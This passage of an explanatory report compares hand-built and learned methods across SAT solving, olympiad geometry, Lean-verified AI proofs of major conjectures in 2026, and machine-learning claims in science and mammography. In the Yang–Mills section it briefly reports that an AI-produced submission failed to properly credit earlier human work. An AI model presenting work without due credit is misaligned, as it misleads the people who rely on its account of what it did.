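| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
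| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the old solvers solved 53 problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one. The new solvers solved 94 on the old computer and 191 on the new one. The gain from changing both was far more than the two separate gains combined, partly because programmers had tuned the new solvers for new machines. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, so the developers of the newer solvers could have used them to improve their programs.

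For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected the winning solvers from past competitions, repaired their code and ran them all on identical computers. They wanted to answer prominent colleagues who had said, as late as 2023, that the field had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024) gives updated counts. Of 400 problems from the 2022 competition, Grasp (1997) solved 7, Chaff (2001) 47, MiniSat (2008) 190, Lingeling (2014) 205 and a version of Kissat (2021) 284.

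Between 2008 and 2014 the number of unsolved problems fell only from 210 to 195, which must have looked like a plateau. By 2021 it had fallen to 116. Biere and colleagues say that progress is slow in most years but jumps every three to five years, when someone finds a better technique, such as simplifying the problem before or during the search.

All of them compete in these contests or help to run them, and they admit that solvers can become too well adapted to the contest. For example, the 2023 winner solved 285 of that year's 400 problems, compared with 232 for the 2022 winner, but on the 2022 problems it solved 272 to the older program's 281. Teams submit some of the problems and may pick ones that suit their own techniques. The long-run trend doesn't depend on this, because newer solvers generally also do better on problems from 2002 and 2011. But the trend may not hold for every use.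 Another group found that winners from 2016 to 2020 mostly did no better than MiniSat on a related task, satisfying as many conditions as possible when they can't all hold.

This is the strongest evidence for steady improvement outside weather forecasting. In one way it is easier to interpret than the forecasting evidence, because the computer was held fixed and only the algorithms can explain the gain. But it supports the claim only if "hand-built methods" is defined broadly, since a SAT solver contains search techniques rather than a specialist's rules about a subject.

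### Geometry by algebra and geometry by rules

Olympiad geometry allows a closer comparison between hand-built and learned methods. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for secondary-school students, and its geometry problems require only elementary facts but much ingenuity.

The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-Tsün published a way of avoiding the ingenuity in 1978. *Wu's method* turns a diagram into coordinates and the theorem into algebra. Take the fact that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the third point at (x, y). That point lies on the circle, so

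f = x² + y² − 1 = 0

The two lines from it to the ends of the diameter are perpendicular if

g = (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0

Multiplying out g gives x² + y² − 1, which is f. So g is zero whenever f is, and the theorem is proved.

A harder problem has many assumptions, f₁ to fₙ. Wu's method first rearranges them so that each equation brings in one new unknown. It then divides g by them in turn, removing one unknown each time, until it reaches

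c × g = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ + remainder

If the remainder is zero, g must be zero whenever all the assumptions hold and c is not zero. The cases where c is zero are usually degenerate ones, such as a triangle whose corners lie on a line. The procedure needs no insight into geometry, but the polynomials can grow until the computer runs out of memory, and a geometer learns almost nothing from the resulting proof.

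The other hand-built approach imitates a geometer. A *deductive database* holds rules that experts chose, such as "if two triangles have equal angles, their sides are in proportion". It applies every rule to the diagram repeatedly until it finds no new facts. This is close to an expert system in the strict sense, although unlike MYCIN it works forward from the facts.

Its weakness is that many proofs need a point or line that isn't in the diagram. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for instance, one can draw a line from the midpoint of the third side to the opposite corner. This makes two triangles with matching sides, and the equal angles then follow from the rules. But a program has infinitely many points to choose from.

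### AlphaGeometry and the laptop

AlphaGeometry, which Trieu Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, uses a language model to choose those points. First, a symbolic engine deduces everything it can, using a deductive database and extra algebra for calculating with angles, ratios and distances. If it doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model adds a new point and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. These two steps repeat as needed.

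The model learned from 100 million artificial examples and no human proofs. A program drew random diagrams, the engine deduced facts about them, and the program traced which points each fact depended on. When the proof of a fact needed a point that the statement didn't mention, that point gave the model an example of a useful construction. The hand-built part of the system therefore produced the training data as well as the deductions.

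Trinh's team tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. It solved 25, while the engine alone solved 14 and Wu's method solved 10. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) reran Wu's method on an ordinary laptop, with five minutes per problem, and got a much better result.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
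| Wu's method, as DeepMind reported it | 10 |
| Symbolic engine alone | 14 |
| Wu's method, rerun | 15 |
| Wu's method and the symbolic engine | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | 27 |

In the combinations, the two programs ran separately, and a problem counted as solved if either solved it. Wu's method solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds, including at least one that no other program had solved. AlphaGeometry had not solved two of the 15. Wu's method might have solved more, because four of the 30 problems couldn't be expressed in the software that Sinha and colleagues used.

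The paper's title slightly overstates the result. On the same problems, the average bronze medallist would have solved 19.3, the average silver medallist 22.9 and the average gold medallist 25.9, so a score of 21 is about midway between bronze and silver. Still, AlphaGeometry with its language model had solved 11 more problems than the engine alone, and running a 46-year-old algorithm alongside the engine reduced that lead to four.

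Hand-built methods later went ahead on this test. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) presents HAGeo, a program that chooses its extra points by hand-written rules of thumb instead of a neural network. It solved 28 of the 30 problems. When it added points at random, it still solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry. This suggests that a fast engine can do well even when the points are not carefully chosen. It doesn't show that AlphaGeometry's model chose points no better than chance, because the two systems may have differed in engine speed and number of attempts.

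The machine-learning side had also improved. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the second version solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the first version solved only 54%. The first version had scored 83% on the earlier set of 30 problems because that set left out problems its formal language couldn't express. DeepMind had extended the language, sped up the symbolic engine and used a stronger language model, so both the symbolic and the learned parts contributed to the improvement.

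General-purpose language models then made the specialised systems look less important. At the 2024 olympiad, DeepMind needed AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for algebra and number theory. People translated the problems into formal language, and the two systems solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six, a gold-medal score. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contest's time limit. One of the five was a geometry problem, which they solved without a geometry engine. HAGeo could also solve the geometry problems from both years, each within 20 seconds, but it couldn't solve any of the other problems.

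### A checker that people built

A language model can write a long, convincing proof that contains a mistake. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013, lets a computer detect such mistakes. A mathematician or a model writes every definition and step in Lean, leaving nothing out. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one has to write the numbers as 2m and 2n, rewrite their sum as 2(m + n), and cite the distributive law. A small program called the *kernel* then accepts or rejects each step, regardless of who wrote the proof or how it was found.

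Working at this level of detail used to be slow. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for help checking a proof of his own that he wasn't entirely sure of. Johan Commelin, who led the effort, expected it could take a year or more, according to Quanta Magazine's *Lean Computer Program Confirms Peter Scholze Proof* (2021). By October 2026 an AI system could put a new research proof into Lean in a day.

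Learned systems can also train on Lean's feedback. AlphaProof trained by writing Lean proofs and keeping those that passed the check, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its own chess games. Like the rules of chess, Lean's hand-built checker can score any number of attempts exactly, but it covers nearly anything mathematicians can state precisely.

The kernel can't check whether a theorem is the one people care about. If a definition is slightly wrong, a valid proof may settle an easier question. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts therefore still have to compare the formal statement with the original.

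### From olympiad problems to famous conjectures

In 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

| Result | Month | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | May | Nine outside mathematicians |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | July | Direct calculation |
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow | September | Lean |
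| The local smoothing conjecture is true | October | Lean |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | October | Lean |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions | October | Lean, and a committee of physicists |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | November | Lean, with several independent checkers |

The first two didn't need Lean. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that if you place n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements where it grows faster than that, and nine mathematicians verified the model's argument. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a certain determinant of a map made of polynomials is a nonzero constant, another set of polynomials can undo the map. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved this. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by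 computing the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the check is extremely quick, though brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

On 6 October OpenAI published results on hundreds of open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems, of which OpenAI listed 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of them, a remarkably high rate for problems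 that mathematicians had left open.

The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how strongly waves can focus at a typical moment. Human mathematicians proved it in two dimensions in 2019. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a space can contain a needle pointing in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved that conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025.

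The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about the limits of SAT solvers. It states that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve a SAT problem with n variables and three variables per condition grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero. Hundreds of papers assumed this. The OpenAI proof means that no such δ exists, so better algorithms are possible in principle than most experts believed. Using this result to build faster solvers will take much more work, and today's solvers already do far better than the worst case on most practical problems.

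The Yang–Mills result shows why people still have to check what a formal theorem states. Yang–Mills theory describes the forces that hold atomic nuclei together, and one part of a million-dollar prize problem is to prove that its quantum version is mathematically well defined. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier human work behind the construction. The other part of the problem, the "mass gap", remained open.

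### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on the line where the real part is ½. If true, this would tightly limit how far the number of primes up to a given number can stray from its expected value.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work, starting in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude supplied a crucial idea near the end.

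The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce an English version, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

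Within a day, volunteers had checked it in four ways, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out:

1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two separate tools confirmed this.
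4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several checkers in other programming languages accepted it.

Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). The same model produced the proof, but the verdict doesn't depend on con-leche alone, because Lean's official kernel and the independent checkers agreed with it. Con-leche also comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

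So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't yet explain why. Many expect this proof to contain a deep idea. The 200-terabyte proof of 2016 was just as unreadable, but it worked through an enormous number of cases, and few people expected to find one in it.

### Learned, hand-built or hybrid?

AlphaGeometry is a hybrid of a language model and a symbolic engine. It solved 25 problems, but only 14 without the language model, and it could not finish a proof without the engine.

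The systems of 2026 are harder to classify, because finding a proof and checking it are separate tasks. Learned models did most of the finding. No hand-built prover had come close to these results, despite decades of steady improvement. The olympiad models of 2025 had already shown that a language model can produce correct proofs without a formal checker. People still helped, most obviously Alpöge, who chose the direction of the search.

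Lean, the hand-built proof checker, mattered more for some results than for others. Without it, mathematicians would still have accepted the Jacobian counterexample and would probably have worked through the local smoothing proof eventually. But they would have had no good reason to believe 250,000 pages about the Riemann hypothesis, so Lean was as essential to that result as the model was.

People also wrote most of what the proof builds on. The proof depends directly only on Mathlib, a library of more than a million lines that volunteers began in 2017. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the work that added the theory of the zeta function and the statement of the hypothesis to the library. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that Lean gets easier and faster to use as the library grows, since everyone can reuse what others have proved.

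In XCON and Cyc, by contrast, each added rule made the rest harder to maintain or slower to use. One reason for the difference is that a new theorem can't make an old one false. Mathlib's maintainers still have to reorganise definitions, but they don't have to update facts when a company changes its products or a doctor meets an exception. Mathlib is therefore a rare case of hand-written expert knowledge that kept growing in value, though much of its recent value comes from learned systems that can use it.

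The mathematics results are also strong evidence against the idea that success doesn't carry over. OpenAI's October release covered most broad areas of mathematics, and the company used one internal model for it rather than training a separate system for each area. This is carry-over in the demanding sense, at least within a subject where every area can use the same checker.

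## Which machine-learning successes in science stalled or shrank under closer testing?

The proof checker Lean rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks. Most sciences have no automatic check like this, so an inflated claim for a learned method can stand for years before anyone tests it properly. Closer testing can show that a method has stopped improving, that it never worked as well as its developers reported, or that it worked in the laboratory but didn't help the people who used it. Only the first of these is a plateau, though sceptics often treat all three as plateaus.

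### Data leakage in 30 fields

Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan have collected the broadest evidence that published results are inflated. Their 2023 paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cites reviews that found data leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

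Leakage can happen when researchers test a model on cases it trained on, or on near-copies of them. It can also happen when they give the model information it would not have in real use, such as whether a patient takes a drug that doctors prescribe only after making the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

A less obvious route runs through missing data. Suppose researchers want to predict civil wars from 100 past cases, half of which ended in war. One of their variables is useless for this, so a model that relies on it gets about 50 cases right by guessing. The variable is also missing for 50 of the cases, and the researchers fill the gaps with a program that looks at every other column in the table, including the one that records whether war broke out. The program tends to fill in one value where there was a war and another where there wasn't. In the extreme case, the model gets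 all 50 of the filled-in cases right and guesses half of the rest:

50 + ½ × 50 = 75

Its score rises from 50% to 75%, although it has learned nothing about war.

*(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning* examines 12 political-science papers on civil-war prediction that had shared data and code. Four had leakage errors, and they were the only four to report that machine learning beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. After the errors were corrected, the machine-learning models did not do substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four.

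The total of 648 papers depends on which fields someone has checked, so it is not an error rate. One review found leakage in 156 of 171 papers on predicting court decisions, and another found it in 18 of 122 papers on brain imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, published on AI Snake Oil, that the total is a vast underestimate. They suspect that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers look harder for mistakes.

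Leakage can also make a field appear to have levelled off. Suppose leakage leads the first paper to report 95% accuracy when the true figure is 75%, and five years later a careful team reaches 85%. The true error rate has fallen by 40%, from 25% to 15%, but published accuracy has dropped from 95% to 85%.

### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

Engineers calculate how air flows around a wing by solving partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. A standard solver divides space into grid cells and time into small steps, as a weather model does. Many research groups have trained neural networks to produce similar answers faster, and some have reported speed-ups of a thousand times or more.

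McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every paper that had used machine learning on such equations for fluids and compared its speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. They judged that 60 of those 76, or 79%, had used a weak baseline, meaning a standard solver that was slower than it needed to be. They considered 14 of the other comparisons fair and two doubtful.

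They applied two rules. One is that the two methods must be equally accurate or take equally long, because any standard solver runs faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. On a flat, two-dimensional problem, a grid with a tenth as many cells along each side has a hundredth as many cells in total. It can usually also take time steps ten times as long, so the work falls by a factor of about

10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

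Developers can report a thousandfold speed-up by timing a neural network against a standard solver on a fine grid, even if the network is only as accurate as that solver on a coarse grid. The solver could have matched the speed-up by running on the coarse grid.

The other rule is that the standard solver must be efficient for the equation being solved. A paper broke this rule if, for example, McGreivy and Hakim could get a much better result by rerunning the comparison with a different solver. In three papers, the abstract gave a comparison with a weaker solver than the one in the main text or appendix. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure whether a paper had followed a rule, they usually assumed it had.

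They also reran the comparisons from ten papers with stronger solvers. Five of the results were:

| Problem | Learned solver, as reported | Against a stronger standard solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional flow (the most-cited paper) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional flow (another paper) | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| One-dimensional advection | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
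| One-dimensional Burgers' equation | 22–75 times faster | 4–10 times slower |
| Two-dimensional Poisson equation | 12 times faster | 35–500 times slower |

The standard solver won in seven of the ten.

Unfavourable results also seem to go unreported. McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 winning papers with a random sample of 60 that used physics-informed neural networks, a type of learned solver that specialists know to be slower than standard ones on these problems. In their abstracts, 80% of the winning papers mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed, compared with only 8% of the others.

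This is strong evidence that the literature exaggerated what learned solvers could do, and in most of the rerun cases the hand-built method was better. But the review doesn't show whether learned solvers were improving, because it didn't track their performance over time. Its search ended in April 2023, and the reruns mostly covered simple shapes in one or two dimensions, for which people have had decades to perfect standard solvers. It also left out weather forecasting, where learned models have beaten a very strong baseline.

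### Predicting what a gene does to a cell

Drug developers want to know how a cell will react if they switch off one of its genes. In an experiment called *Perturb-seq*, biologists turn genes up or down in thousands of cells, then sequence each cell's RNA to see how active its other genes have become. They can't test every combination this way, since 20,000 genes make about 200 million pairs.

Several groups therefore trained neural networks to predict the results. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported in 2023 that the GEARS network outperformed the alternatives. Other groups built *foundation models*, large networks that learn general patterns from millions of cells and then train briefly on the task.

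Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines. In one test, the models trained on data from cells in which one of 100 genes or one of 62 gene pairs had been turned up, then predicted the effects of turning up 62 other pairs. The baseline added the effects of the two individual genes. If gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale and gene B raises it by 2, the baseline predicts an increase of 3 units when both are turned up. All seven deep-learning models made substantially larger errors than this baseline.

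The sum can't predict an *interaction*, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects would not suggest. Finding interactions is the main reason to want a more complex model, but none of the seven found them better than a baseline that always predicted no change.

Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues also tested predictions for single genes that the models had never seen disturbed. None of the deep-learning models they ran consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a prediction that just averaged the responses to disturbing each gene in the training data. Only a linear model that had also learned from gene-disturbance experiments in another type of cell consistently did better. This suggests that the foundation models had trained on the wrong kind of data, since most of their millions of cells had not been disturbed.

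The team asked the models' developers to check its code and used data that the developers of three of the models had chosen. It tested only four datasets, all from cancer cells. But Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) reached a similar result at the drug company Pfizer in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, and *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets.

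Weak baselines were again part of the problem. GEARS's developers had compared it with an older network, a model that predicted no change, and one that passed effects along a map of which genes influence which, but not with a plain average. However, deep learning mostly lost to simpler machine learning. A linear model fitted to data is itself a learned method, so its success does not support the argument for expert systems.

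### Were the scores at fault?

Defenders of the deep-learning models replied that the usual scores favour predictions that carry no information. Suppose that disturbing a gene changes 20 others by 1 unit each and leaves 980 alone. A model that predicts no change has a total squared error of 20. Another model gets all 20 changes exactly right but is off by 0.15 on each of the other 980 genes, so its error is

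980 × 0.15² ≈ 22

It scores worse, although it is far more useful to a biologist.

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, a 2025 preprint, tested whether the scores used to judge these models clearly separate a prediction known to be nearly perfect from one known to be uninformative. Across 14 datasets, several common scores often failed to do so. On scores that passed this test, deep-learning models beat the average, the no-change prediction and the linear model, and sometimes even the sum of separate effects.

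Part of the disagreement may come from mixing easy and hard cases. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the test cases and did badly on about 30%. Deep-learning models did better on that 30%, where they could predict which genes would respond and in which direction, but not by how much. An overall average hides this advantage because it includes so many easy cases.

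The benchmarks of 2026 have not settled the argument. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets. For gene pairs in which at least one gene was familiar, simple baselines often still did best. A deep-learning model called PerturbNet was clearly best at identifying which genes would respond, but no method reliably generalized to new cell types. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on the scoring method. In one of its tests, all nine models had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured changes, yet they identified only about 35% of the 50 genes that responded most strongly.

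*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods. The best overall was a random forest, a fairly simple learned method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its information about genes came from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions that biologists maintain.

Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested more than 600 models. They work for GenBio AI, which builds foundation models, but some of their results were unfavourable to such models. The ten best ways of describing a gene to the computer all drew on existing knowledge, such as databases of which proteins interact. In one type of cell, simply averaging the effects of the most similar genes, using the best of these descriptions, closed 77% of the gap between the plain average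 and the estimated limit set by experimental error. Both results favour hybrids that rely heavily on human knowledge, much as Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues recommend for chemical synthesis.

### A blind contest for virtual cells

A blind test avoids some of these disputes. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has run one every year since 2025. For the first, it measured how human embryonic stem cells responded when it reduced the activity of each of 300 genes, and kept some of the results secret. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines. Almost all of them had a higher average error per gene than the baseline.

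As with RNA structure, hybrids did well. The winning team combined a foundation model with simple statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training data. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) reports that a model first published in 1970 came 15th. Teams also found they could raise one of the scores by making all their predicted changes larger, so a high placing didn't always mean that a model captured the biology better.

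The second contest was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams had to predict responses in cell types for which they had seen no disturbed examples, and the final ranking combined six scores. A laboratory at the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399, and the headline of DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) says the top seven teams all drew on real experiments. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, a very large collection of cell data, which fits the earlier finding that data from disturbed cells matter most. But the tasks and scoring changed between the two years, so comparing the contests can't yet show whether the field is improving or has levelled off. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, says "the jury is still out" on foundation models for this task.

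Some claims in biology have had even less testing. In *AI badly needs a dose of skepticism*, Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist at Johns Hopkins University, criticizes claims that models can predict the effect of any mutation from DNA alone. He calls them largely unfalsifiable because nobody will ever test billions of mutations. He is right to ask for independent checks, but they don't need to cover every mutation. Comparing a model's predictions with unpublished results for a few hundred randomly chosen mutations would give a good estimate of how often it is right.

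### New materials, or old ones?

In November 2023 *Nature* published two papers on materials together. Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, which had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that had reportedly made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

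A crystal counts as stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. GNoME produced candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimated their energies. A physics-based calculation then checked the most promising ones, and the results went back into the network's training data. After several rounds, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed the check, up from under 6%.

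The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements. DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed out that other laboratories had independently made more than 700 of the predicted materials. Both sides can be right, because GNoME predicted the result of an energy calculation, and a crystal can pass that test without being useful.

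The A-Lab's problems were more serious. It used models trained on published recipes to help choose its own, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An X-ray instrument then measured the product, and software analyzed the data to identify it. If the yield was too low, the system tried another recipe. The lab reported 41 successes among 58 targets.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues checked the X-ray results by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The automatic analysis was often poor. They also thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which two elements share the same positions at random, whereas the predictions had assumed that each element occupies its own positions.

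Heat favours such disorder. What matters at a temperature T is the free energy,

G = H − T × S

where H is roughly the energy that the calculation supplies and S is the entropy, which is higher in a disordered crystal. If two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the mixing adds k × ln 2 of entropy per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 1,000 kelvin, a modest temperature for a furnace, this lowers the free energy by about 0.06 electronvolts per position. That can be enough to make the disordered crystal the stable one, but a calculation that leaves out temperature misses it.

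Ceder accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots made many of the compounds they attempted, or something close to them. The weak point was judging whether a product was new, which the claim of discovery depended on.

The same problem came up in 2025 with a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Microsoft researchers had designed it with their model MatterGen, and a partner laboratory had made it. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the compound was a disordered material first reported in 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data.

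Learned methods for materials have nevertheless kept improving. Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark, tests how well models predict which crystals are stable according to the physics-based calculation. The best scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.6 in 2023 to above 0.9 in 2025, partly because the newer models had far more training data. The networks now imitate the calculation very well, but that doesn't correct for what the calculation leaves out.

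### Mammography's first attempt

Mammography is a clearer example of a method that spread widely without helping. In 1998 American regulators approved the first *computer-aided detection* program for breast X-rays, which marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon paid extra for its use, and by 2008 radiologists used such programs on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Like the image-recognition programs that AlexNet later displaced, most of these were hybrids that used hand-designed features, such as clusters of bright specks.

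In early tests, the programs marked many cancers that radiologists had missed, but results in ordinary clinics were much worse. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on about 429,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women correctly given the all-clear fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

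Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2015 of about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and their false-alarm rates were almost the same.

Part of the problem is that false marks far outnumber cancers. If five women in every 1,000 have cancer and the program puts two false marks on each mammogram, radiologists have to dismiss about 2,000 false marks for every five cancers, and most radiologists will learn to ignore the marks.

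The old software did better when it was used in place of a second radiologist. In many European countries two radiologists read every mammogram, and a British trial of 31,000 women tested whether one radiologist with the software could replace two without it. The single reader with software found 198 of 227 cancers, compared with 199 for the pair, and called back slightly more women for further tests. So the software could apparently substitute for a second reader in a careful trial, even though it added nothing measurable in American clinics, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

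### The MASAI trial

Researchers tried computer-aided mammography again with deep learning. In the Swedish trial MASAI, a neural network gave each woman's mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, where researchers led the trial, the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read the scan, and the program also marked suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists thus still read all the scans in the trial, although Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that deep learning would soon outperform them.

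The trial randomly assigned women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. The final numbers were 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Kohli's (2026) *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and that an early analysis found they detected 29% more cancers. If one scan in ten goes to two readers and the rest go to one, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% reduction that is close to the reported saving.

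Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of that result. These are often aggressive, so a program that finds dangerous cancers early should reduce their number.

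| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly given the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval rates work out at about 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. Those numbers also explain the third row:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

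Some news reports said that AI had cut later diagnoses by 12%, but the difference was only 11 cancers and could easily be due to chance. The trial's design supported the more modest conclusion that the rate with AI was not meaningfully worse than with two readers. The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but it was mostly because screening found 76 more cancers, and the trial can't show how many of those would ever have become dangerous. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports fewer aggressive and advanced interval cancers in the AI group, which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

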